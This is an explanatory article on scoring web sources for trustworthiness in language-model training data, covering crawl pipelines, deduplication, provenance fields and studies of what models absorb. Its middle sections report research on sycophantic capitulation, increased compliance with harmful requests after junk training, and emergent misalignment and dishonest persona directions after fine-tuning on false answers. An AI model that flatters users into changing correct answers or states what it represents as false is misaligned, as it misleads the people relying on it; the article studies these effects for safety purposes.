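# Scoring the trustworthiness of web sources in training data, and whether it keeps bad human behaviour out of language models

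## How web text becomes training data, and what trust scoring is meant to do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on trillions of words, most of them from public web pages. The model learns vocabulary and facts from those pages, and it can also pick up the behaviour of the people who wrote them. Those people were sometimes wrong, and some were abusive, flattering or dishonest. Developers would like a model to learn from such writing without copying that behaviour.

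One proposed defence is to judge a document by its publisher. The developer records which website each document came from, scores every website for how reliable its factual claims are, and then removes the text of low-scoring sites, trains on less of it, or labels it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that human readers already adjust for where a text comes from, whereas language models "process all content as equivalent samples". Their example is Apple's Tim Cook, who is the subject of both serious biographies and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

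A trust score measures a source's factual reliability. How much that reliability has to do with conduct, such as abuse, flattery and deceit, is an open question. Answering it takes some knowledge of how a page gets from a website into a model.

### From a newspaper's website to a training set

In an invented example, a regional newspaper called the Gazette publishes an accurate report on the town budget at gazette.example, and forty readers comment below it, several of them abusively.

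A web page first has to get into a crawl, a bulk download by a program that finds addresses and fetches the pages. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for Mozilla, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered version of this archive. The archive supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data for GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

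Common Crawl ranks domains by how few links separate them from the rest of the web, and takes more pages from those that rank high. The Gazette therefore gets in if enough other sites lead to it, unless it blocks crawlers, as the New York Times and Facebook do. Baack reports that Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hate speech for researchers who study it, and expects whoever uses the archive to filter it.

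At this point the source of the text is on record. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes three types of file: one for the page as the server sent it, one for metadata such as links and response headers, and one for the plain text. Even the plain text comes with a header, which in Common Crawl's published sample gives the page's full address and the time of the crawl. The sample header doesn't include the author or the date of publication.

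Developers use the address early, but for a narrow purpose. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, checked addresses against a blocklist of adult sites before extracting any text. A tool such as Resiliparse or Trafilatura then strips out menus, advertisements and footers and keeps what it classifies as the main text. The forty comments survive only if they are in the page's code and the tool counts them as content. Resiliparse does not reliably recover the publication date, according to *CORTEX* (2026), which therefore ran Trafilatura as well. The four other pipelines in the paper's comparison do not extract metadata at all.

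The fullest public account of the next steps comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models together with their training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. A blocklist for spam and adult sites, followed by rules on length, symbols, repetition and language, cut these to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies. The team then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and kept the most recently crawled version from each group. After a final step to remove repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, about one in 26.

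The rule about near-copies affects source scoring because it can keep a copy and discard the original. Suppose a content farm copies the Gazette's report under its own header, and the crawler visits the farm a week after the newspaper. The rule keeps the farm's version and discards the Gazette's. The report is just as accurate, but its address now belongs to a site that didn't write it.

The order of the steps also varies. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removed exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. It then applied a blacklist of spam and adult domains, which removed a further 2.3 billion. In that order, whether the blacklist removes a text can depend on which copy was kept.

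Some pipelines now change the text itself. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the extraction tool and the filtering rules with one small language model, which leaves a page as it is, edits it, deletes it or rewrites it. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions for a later stage of training. It is unclear whether a trust score for such a question should measure the reliability of Reddit, the commenter or the rewriting model.

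The next step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text to train on. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 tiers using a quality classifier, a program that estimates how useful or well written a text is. They trained many small models on different mixtures to find good proportions between topics. They also repeated the better text. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40 per cent is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. Wikipedia is a separate collection, but the team did not use the publisher to sort the ordinary web text.

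Developers usually leave web addresses out of the text they train a model on. Software joins documents end to end into long sequences with a marker between them, and in the standard set-up that *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes, the only thing added in front of each document is a start marker. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses a news collection in which every article has a web address, a year and a country, but its ordinary version of an article includes only the title and the text. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) calls models trained this way "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from. Many training collections still hold the addresses, as Gao and colleagues point out, so leaving them out is a choice of format, and a developer can instead put a source tag (the address,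 or a rating) in front of the text.

This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training, which makes no use of website addresses, then turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team did this in three steps. They trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward makes good ones more likely. For ChatGPT, Baack recounts, OpenAI paid workers to rank the model's answers from best to worst.

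Olmo 3 is well documented, but it may not be typical. Baack notes that the companies behind GPT-4 and Llama 2 disclosed nothing about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether such companies already score publishers.

### Why a model reproduces conduct that nobody asked for

In pretraining the model has one task. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training pushes up the sum

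log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and does so across all the documents in the collection. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.01 and training lifts that to 0.1, the word's term rises from about −4.6 to −2.3.

The sum has no term for truth, manners or who wrote the text. Each token of a correct figure in the Gazette's report counts the same as each token of an insult in the comment thread below it. Suppose that in such threads an insult follows the mayor's name three times in ten. The model that predicts these threads best will give an insult a probability of about 30% at that point. It learns to do this by becoming accurate about comment sections, without any developer writing a rule in favour of insults.

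The model has also learned to predict newspaper prose, where insults are rare, so its output depends on what the preceding text resembles. If a user pastes in an angry complaint about the council, the model may continue with abuse the user did not ask for, because abuse often followed such text in the training data. Similarly, it may produce flattery after text that resembles a sales page, or praise after text that resembles a paid review. Baack writes that base models do not reliably follow instructions and are very likely to reproduce problematic or biased material from their training data. Post-training is supposed to correct this.

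### Terms

A document's *provenance* is the record of its address, publisher, author and date, and of how it got into the dataset. IBM's definition, quoted in RAND's *Data Provenance*, also covers both the origin of data and its processing. For the budget report, full provenance would include the reporter's name, the day of publication, the crawl that fetched the page and the duplicates the developer removed.

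The *source* is whoever is responsible for a text. In practice this usually means the registered web domain, because the crawl records domains. According to the demonstration page *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, Common Crawl's index groups subdomains under their registered domain, so sport.gazette.example and gazette.example are one source. The forty commenters' text is also attributed to the Gazette, although the newspaper employs none of them.

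A *trust score* is a number or label for how far readers can rely on a source's factual claims, for example 0.9 out of 1 for the Gazette. RAND lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the possible inputs. The model in *TRACE* (2025) uses a similar scale, from 0.1 for completely unreliable to 1.0 for perfectly reliable, but it rates the text of a statement, not its publisher.

A *quality score* estimates how useful or well written a document is. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, rates pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. A clear, well-organised guide to a cancer cure that does not work could score well on this scale. Quality scores can also take accuracy into account. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes factual accuracy among its filter's criteria, along with grammar and information density, but the filter still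 rates one document at a time.

*Conduct* is how a model treats people and handles tasks, as distinct from which facts it states. A model shows bad conduct when it praises a hopeless business plan because the author sounds proud of it, even if every figure in its reply is right.

*Absorption* is a lasting change in a model's beliefs or conduct that comes from text in its training. For example, a model has absorbed the claim that the useless cancer cure works if pretraining on many pages that make the claim leads it to recommend the cure to a patient who asked an open question. Repeating the claim only because the patient pasted in an article is not absorption, since the effect does not carry over to the next conversation.

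### Three claims behind the defence

For trust scoring to keep bad conduct out of an assistant, three separate things have to be true.

1. Measurement: the score tracks how reliable the source really is.
2. Overlap: unreliable sources carry more of the unwanted conduct than reliable ones do.
3. Persistence: acting on the score changes the finished assistant, and not only the base model.

Measurements of a source's trustworthiness can fail because raters disagree, the publisher games the signals, or the web address belongs to a content farm that copied somebody else's work.

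The overlap between trustworthiness and good behaviour can fail even when the scores are accurate, as the Gazette shows. Its reporters get their facts right, so it deserves its 0.9. Suppose its budget report runs to 800 words and the readers' comments to 2,000. If the extraction tool keeps both, about 70 per cent of the text from that page comes from readers, including their insults, and all of it enters the training set with the newspaper's high score. Suppose also that a hobbyist's website politely and patiently argues that visitors from space built the pyramids. It deserves a low score and gets 0.2. A developer who removes everything below 0.5 would keep the insults and lose the polite text, making the training set slightly ruder even though both sites were scored correctly.

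The two invented websites show only that this can happen. The claim that falsehoods and bad conduct overlap is about averages, and there is a respectable argument for it. A scam site lies about its product and also flatters and pressures its readers, so removing the site removes both the falsehoods and the bad conduct. We would have to count sites to find out whether the web as a whole is more like the scam site or the Gazette. If it is more like the Gazette, trust scoring may still be worth doing, but it would reduce a model's factual errors without improving its conduct.

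The effect of cleaning web text may not last through post-training. Training on good answers might suppress insults whether or not the developer had cleaned the text first, so users would see no difference. Post-training might also introduce bad conduct that no selection of websites would prevent, for instance if raters reward answers that flatter them. However, cleaning could still help if post-training only hides a habit learned in pretraining, because the habit could resurface when a conversation takes an unusual turn. A model that never learned the habit would not have this problem. Testing these possibilities requires comparing finished assistants, since post-training can erase differences between base models.

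## Which undesirable behaviours models take from human text

Removing a website from the training data can only prevent behaviour that its text would have taught. An assistant can also develop bad habits because of post-training, the design of the network, or chance in the training run. Researchers have tried to separate these causes for several kinds of behaviour, and the results vary by behaviour.

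### Falsehoods

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, a model asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot may wrongly warn of arthritis. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This would be expected if the false answers come from the training text, because a larger model predicts web text more accurately, including its misconceptions. The 58 per cent figure does not measure how often GPT-3 is truthful in everyday use, because the researchers had removed many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly.

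In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved much more after training on human feedback. The base model had evidently picked up both the myths and the corrections, and post-training made it favour the corrections. Higher scores since then are hard to interpret because the questions have been online for years. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) built a set of factual claims from TruthfulQA's reference answers, and they warn that models may have seen 66 of the claims in training because these repeat the published wording.

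Repeating misconceptions is the behaviour with the plainest connection to a source's reliability. With flattery the connection is much less obvious.

### Flattery

A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. The usual explanation is that raters reward sycophancy in post-training. Huang and Cai examined this explanation by testing 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in its training) from 30 training histories of openly released models. Of these checkpoints, 504 dated from pretraining.

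In each trial the model reads a short first-person account, such as one by somebody who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint has the same answer to defend. The user then states an opposing opinion, questions the answer ("Are you sure?") or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The neutral remark matters because models also abandon verdicts under no pressure at all. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, the average probability of this was 0.46. Huang and Cai therefore measure giving in, which they call capitulation, as a difference:

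capitulation = P(verdict changes | opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark),

averaged over both planted verdicts. A value of 0.5 means that the user's opinion makes a change of verdict 50 percentage points more likely.

In OLMo-3 7B this figure jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining on selected data. The developers introduced text in the form of instructions and answers at that point. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in at its first published checkpoint, and its figure showed no trend over the rest of pretraining. The figure for the Apertus 8B base model was only 0.10, but training on example answers raised it to 0.27. Across 29 of the histories, the figure changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released model, rising in some and falling in others. Most of these models were therefore sycophantic before post-training,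 and post-training adjusted the amount.

This does not show that the models learned sycophancy from websites. The jump in OLMo-3 came with instruction data, which developers mostly take from purpose-built datasets, so scoring web domains would do little to prevent it. K2-Horizon is a better candidate for sycophancy learned from ordinary text, but Huang and Cai caution that they cannot isolate a cause because data, training objectives and model size vary together across these models. Their measure also counts every change of verdict under pressure, including changes from wrong to right. By contrast, an anonymous 2026 study they cite found that base models seldom gave up their own correct answers when a user merely challenged them, while post-trained models did. Perhaps models abandon an answer somebody else wrote for them more readily than one they produced themselves.

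Huang and Cai also tested whether a released model's earlier checkpoints predict which verdicts it changes under pressure, after allowing for verdicts that vary without any pressure. For stated opinions, the checkpoint after preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining prediction error in six released models, while the base model removed at most 15 per cent. Post-training can make assistants built on the same base model respond very differently. On the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant, though both were built on Llama-3.1 8B.

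Cleaner web text might make a model less likely to give in overall, but post-training would still largely determine in which situations it does. The exceptions are models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on example answers. These models kept much more of the base model's pattern.

### Biased judgement

Many people prefer a treatment with a "90 per cent survival rate" to one with a "10 per cent mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. This is a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from logic, and language models show many such biases.

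*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests which stage of training causes the biases. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own dataset of instructions and answers and on the other model's, with three random seeds for every combination. If the instruction data cause the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, the similarity should be between versions of the same pretrained model.

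The team measured 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The normalised difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1. The team then tested which way of grouping the models best put those with similar lists of 32 scores together. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining therefore matters more than instruction data, though 0.104 is a loose grouping. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

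For the three biases that the paper scores before and after fine-tuning, the base models score close to zero. The biases appeared only after fine-tuning, sometimes in opposite directions in different models. In one test of whether a model's prior beliefs affect its judgement of a valid argument, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. Swapping the instruction data mostly left the direction unchanged. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining plants a latent tendency and fine-tuning brings it out. If so, a developer who tested only the base model could easily miss the biases.

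The experiment does not trace the biases to any particular text. The team did not pretrain any models from scratch, and OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, so either difference could explain the result. Even if the text is responsible, a trust score may not help much. When a reliable newspaper reports that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate, the figure is accurate but the framing is favourable. Removing unreliable sites would leave such reports in the training data.

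### Antisocial traits

A model that predicts human text well can imitate both kind and malicious people. Researchers can look for this ability in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. For a trait such as cruelty, the activations for cruel text often differ from those for harmless text along one direction, which researchers call a persona vector.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four such directions in OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For "evil" they had the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and of a harmless counterpart. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. They then averaged the activations at one layer and subtracted:

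v = (mean activation on evil text) − (mean activation on harmless text).

To check that v captures the trait, they steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it generated text. If v does capture the trait, the text should become more evil.

The team repeated this at 17 pretraining checkpoints. Working vectors for the three unpleasant traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and perhaps earlier, since the model could not write coherently enough to test before then. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction), but they could still steer the finished assistant after all of its post-training. Preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic effects more than any other step, but did not remove them.

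These vectors show what a model can be steered to do, not how it normally behaves. Without steering, the base model's continuations averaged less than 2 out of 100 for evil. Early evil vectors had almost no effect on the released assistant version of Apertus-8B, the second model in the study.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, while the traits form, but they don't establish which text forms them. The traits form early, which is a problem for any filter that removes unreliable websites. If so little text is enough to form them, the cruelty described in accurate crime reports and history books would probably suffice, and the filter would keep those sources because they would score highly.

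### The "brain rot" experiment

Researchers can test the influence of text directly by removing some from the training data, such as toxic comments or stories about misbehaving AI, or by adding some. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small assistants on posts from Twitter/X and measured what changed. They selected junk posts from a set of a million public posts in two ways.

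The engagement definition depends only on a post's length and popularity. Junk is any post shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control posts are longer than 100 tokens and have none. For the sensationalism definition, GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait, misinformation or showing off, and as high quality if they were accurate, well-sourced or thoughtful. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 per cent of the time. This definition is closer to a trust score because it includes accuracy, but it mixes accuracy with style.

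Each junk and control set held 1.22 million tokens, and the training settings were the same. The team then trained all the models on the same 5,000 example answers. The relevant comparison is between the junk and control models, because any extra training can disturb a finished assistant.

Xing and colleagues report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Under both definitions of junk, g exceeded 0.3 for reasoning and for handling long texts, though these estimates are rough because they come from only four models. When Llama3 8B went from no junk to all junk under the engagement definition, its accuracy on school science questions fell from 72.1 to 57.2 per cent, and its overall score for handling long texts fell from 89.7 to 71.0. In most of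 the science questions it got wrong, the model had answered without reasoning first.

The results for conduct are less consistent. The table gives scores out of 100, under the engagement definition, for compliance with harmful requests (measured by AdvBench) and for psychopathy (measured by TRAIT, a personality test). Lower is better for both.

| Model | Harmful requests: before | Control posts | Junk posts | Psychopathy: before | Control posts | Junk posts |
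|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

When junk posts were defined without regard to truth, they made all four models more willing to help with harmful requests than control posts did, by an average of about 12 points. When junk was defined by sensationalism, which has some connection to truth, the average difference was only about 1 point. On a second safety test, the average differences were about 6 and 3.5 points, respectively. Junk chosen for sensationalism therefore did less damage to the models' conduct.

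When the team separated length from popularity in Llama3, short posts raised the harmful-request score by 28.6 points over long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 over unpopular ones. Training on a random sample of posts brought the score to 83.1, and training on ordinary web text from the C4 dataset brought it to 75.2. Part of the harm therefore comes from giving a finished assistant any further pretraining, and more of it comes from short posts, regardless of their popularity.

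Xing and colleagues accept that personality questionnaires in which people describe themselves may not suit language models, which can make up answers that reveal nothing about how they would act. They chose the TRAIT test because the model has to pick a course of action in a concrete situation, and they defend it as robust to changes of wording. Their control results are a further reason for caution. Only Llama3 became dramatically more "psychopathic", but its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 even when it was trained only on the supposedly clean control text, which consisted of long, unpopular posts. Both kinds of post lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 21.5 to about 2 or less.

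After training on 50,000 example answers instead of 5,000, the damaged Llama3 still did about 17 points worse than the undamaged model on both reasoning and harmful requests. This suggests that the damage is hard to undo, although Olmo 3's three-step post-training is much heavier than training on 50,000 example answers. A learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step smaller, prevented most of the loss of ability in the first place.

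Xing and colleagues do not claim to have simulated pretraining from scratch, where a vast amount of other text would dilute the junk. They also cannot tell how much falsehood contributed to any change in conduct, because junk posts contained more insults and anger than control posts under both definitions. The posts' tone may explain such a change just as well as their accuracy does.

### From false facts to bad conduct

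Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether false but harmless statements can have the same effect. If they can, a score for factual reliability would be relevant to how models behave.

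The team collected questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and had a model write wrong answers to them, then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For one problem whose answer is 108, the mildest version gives 110 because of a slip in the last multiplication, while a middle version gives 324 because of a misread quantity. In trivia, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the worst puts it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico.

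They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on each level separately and then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4 per cent after training on the mildest mathematical errors and over 60 per cent after training on the worst. The model kept most of its general ability. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more the fine-tuned model misbehaved.

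The paper's explanation is that the model asserts things it still represents as false. After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions, yet when choosing from a list that included the true answer, it still gave the true one the higher probability. The paper calls this disagreement internal inconsistency. Both the inconsistency and the misalignment increased as the training answers became more wrong.

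A second experiment with single facts tests the explanation more closely. The researchers picked 12 facts that the model clearly treated as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and trained it to say the opposite. They generated one dataset by telling a model to give false answers on the subject and never admit it. They generated the other by describing a world in which, for example, Remain had won, along with the consequences, and telling the model that this was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both datasets contained only ordinary questions and answers.

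Both versions taught the model to state the falsehood. The team tested what the model still represented as true with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The more strongly the activations still represented the true fact, the more the model misbehaved. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent story produced less misalignment than the instructed lie for 11 of the 12 facts. It also left most of the models representing the falsehood as true, so what they stated conflicted less with what they represented as true.

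This supports the explanation but does not quite prove it, because the two datasets differ in wording as well as in how deeply the model accepts the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found traces of a more sycophantic style in the instructed lies. The model may also be learning what sort of character it is playing. In the experiment with graded errors, the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming all strengthened as the answers got worse. If the model already learned a dishonest character in pretraining, as the persona-vector results suggest, answering dishonestly thousands of times might be enough to make it adopt that character.

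Safety filters would have missed nearly all of this data. On the single-fact datasets, Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the text, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged between 76 and 99 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A calm statement that Britain never left the European Union is false but not unsafe. This is probably the best argument for scoring sources, because a publisher that regularly prints such claims should get a low score however politely it writes.

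### Why pretraining may be different

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned their models on questions and answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They acknowledge that they did not test training on documents, mid-training or full fine-tuning. There are several reasons to expect a different result from false web pages in pretraining.

In the experiment, the assistant itself gives the false answer, whereas on a web page someone else makes the claim. A model can learn that people on a flat-earth forum say the earth is flat without saying so itself when a user asks. How well models keep such claims separate from their own answers, and whether a source tag helps, is another question.

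The explanation in *Knowingly Wrong* also requires the model to have already learned the true fact, and at the start of pretraining it has learned none. If most of the pages it is trained on about a subject repeat the same falsehood, it will tend to learn the falsehood as true, much as it did with the coherent story about Remain. By the paper's logic, the result should be a model that is mistaken but otherwise behaves fairly well. The danger would be greater late in training, when a model that has learned the truth is trained on a concentrated batch of text that denies it.

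The degree of error matters too. The figure of over 60 per cent comes from training on a dataset in which every answer was wrong and close to nonsense, whereas the mildest errors in mathematics led to misalignment in only 4 per cent of answers. People who publish unreliable websites usually want to be believed, so most of the errors on those sites are plausible, and a pretraining set mixes them with a great deal of accurate text.

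Finally, *Knowingly Wrong* tested the model straight after fine-tuning, with no post-training in between to correct it. A fairer test of trust scoring would pretrain one model with added documents that are false but polite and another with accurate documents on the same subjects, give both the same post-training, and compare how the two assistants treat people.

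## Recording where each document came from

A developer can score a document's source only if the dataset still records what that source was. A full record would include the page's address, author and licence, the dates it was published and crawled, the changes the developer made, and a hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and even a small change to a file almost always produces a different one.

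The dates matter because websites change hands, and some people buy expired domains for their good reputation. Suppose a newspaper closed in 2019 and a casino advertiser now owns its domain. A trust score from 2026 would rate the advertiser's site, and without a date the developer cannot tell that an article from 2014 came from the newspaper.

### Which fields survive

Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* shows the records for one of the organisation's own web pages, which it crawled twice in October 2025. Each index entry gives the page's address, the crawl time to the second, the file type, the language, a hash and the page's position in the archive. The archive's record adds a unique ID and the server's IP address. Neither has a field for the author, publication date or licence. If a page names its author, another program has to find the name in the page's code.

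The two crawls were two days apart, and their hashes differ. The article may still be the same, because the hash covers the whole page as the server sent it, and a new advertisement is enough to change it. Matching hashes would have meant that the two files were identical.

Baack found that developers mostly start from a few filtered versions of this archive, so source scoring depends on the fields those versions keep. The table compares the fields in Common Crawl's record with those in three open datasets. The *Dataset Card for C4*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists the fields of C4, an early filtered version. Hugging Face also describes the fields of its own dataset, FineWeb. The last column covers the Dolma 3 pool, the collection behind Olmo 3, whose fields appear in a copy on Hugging Face.

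| Field | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb | Dolma 3 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full address | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time of crawl | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hash | of the page | no | no | of the text |
| Number of copies found | no | no | no | yes |
| Publication date | no | no | no | no |
| Author | no | no | no | no |
| Licence of the page | no | no | no | no |

All three keep the address, from which a developer can work out the registered domain. FineWeb also keeps the ID and archive location of every page, so a developer can go back to the original and look for an author or publication date. Some of these details can be lost when people make new datasets from old ones. Hugging Face's *DCLM-baseline* keeps most of the details in Common Crawl's record, including the hash. Hugging Face's *DCLM 100BT*, a subset of 89 million documents, keeps the address but has no field for the hash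 or the crawl date.

Developers usually describe the processing steps once for a whole dataset. FineWeb's description lists its filters in order, links to the code and explains that the pipeline replaces email addresses with made-up ones. The Dolma 3 pool records more detail, with fields for each document's language score and the ranges of text to remove.

FineWeb and the Dolma 3 pool both have open licences, which are easy to misread because they cover the collections without settling the copyright of each page. According to the description of one Hugging Face collection that draws on Dolma 3, the licence is no "blanket claim" about the underlying documents.

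Even the licences of whole datasets are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and published the results in 2024. It found that on popular hosting sites more than 70 per cent of licences were missing and the error rate was above 50 per cent. People had deliberately assembled and published these datasets, so the licences of individual pages in a web crawl are unlikely to be better documented.

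People outside a company usually cannot see these records. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers who release a new general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's template asks for the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains. Outsiders can check such a list against published trust ratings, but they cannot tell from it whose text the developer took from each domain.

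### A domain is not an author

Readers' comments usually have the same web address as the article above them, so recording the full address does not distinguish the Gazette's reporters from its abusive commenters. The page's code often marks where the comments begin, so an extraction tool could label each passage as article or comment before discarding the code. None of the datasets in the table has a field for such a label.

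Blogging platforms are hard to score because they have many authors. Suppose a platform has 1,000 writers, 50 of whom promote fake cures. If the platform gets a score of 0.7 and the developer removes everything below 0.5, the fake cures stay in. If raters notice them and lower the score to 0.4, the developer also removes the other 950 writers' posts.

Common Crawl's index partly solves this problem. It has separate columns for the host name, the registered domain and the "private domain", as *Index to WARC Files and URLs in Columnar Format* (Nagel, 2018) shows. On a platform that gives every writer a subdomain, anna.blogs.example and ben.blogs.example share a registered domain but have different private domains if the platform is on a public list of such services. The private domain does not distinguish writers on platforms that put the writer's name later in the address, as in blogs.example/anna,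 but a developer could write a rule for each of those platforms.

Smaller units are also harder to score. A rater can read enough of a large newspaper to judge it, but few people will rate a blog with twelve posts. The developer must then guess a score for most blogs or give them the platform's average, which again gives honest blogs the same score as blogs that promote fake cures.

Quotation causes errors at every level. When the Gazette quotes a false claim by the mayor and corrects it in the next paragraph, both the claim and the correction get the newspaper's score of 0.9. An accurate government report quoted on a conspiracy site gets the site's low score. To record who is speaking, a program has to use the text as well as the web address.

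### Which copy survives

Republication matters more because developers remove near-copies and usually keep one address for each text. The common method is MinHash. *FineWeb2* uses it with the same settings as FineWeb, which split each document into runs of five consecutive words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either. The program computes 112 codes for each document, and each code has a probability *s* of matching the corresponding code of the other document. It sorts the codes into 14 groups of eight and treats the documents as copies if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of a match in one group is s⁸, so

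P(treated as copies) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Changing four scattered words in a 400-word story lowers *s* to about 0.9, and the program catches more than 99.9 per cent of such pairs. When *s* is 0.75, it catches 77 per cent. If a newspaper prints only the first half of the story, *s* is about 0.5 and the program catches 5 per cent, so the shortened version normally stays in the data as a separate document with the newspaper's score.

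In a hypothetical example, a news agency publishes an accurate report that a manufacturer is recalling a dangerous heater. The crawler finds nearly identical copies at five web addresses.

| Address | Trust score | Published | Crawled |
|---|---|---|---|
| agency.example | 0.95 | 1 March | 9 March |
| gazette.example | 0.90 | 2 March | 7 March |
| broadcaster.example | 0.80 | 2 March | 12 March |
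| portal.example | 0.60 | 3 March | 4 March |
| scraper.example | 0.10 | 5 March | 20 March |

The story's score depends on which copy the developer keeps:

- The most recently crawled copy, which is the rule for Olmo 3, comes from the scraper, so the story gets 0.10.
- The earliest crawled copy comes from the portal, and the story gets 0.60.
- The copy with the highest trust score comes from the agency, and the story gets 0.95.

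Under the first rule, a developer who removes everything scoring below 0.5 would lose the story, although four of the five sites pass the threshold. None of the rules identifies the original copy. The earliest publication date would identify it here, but the datasets in the table do not record that date.

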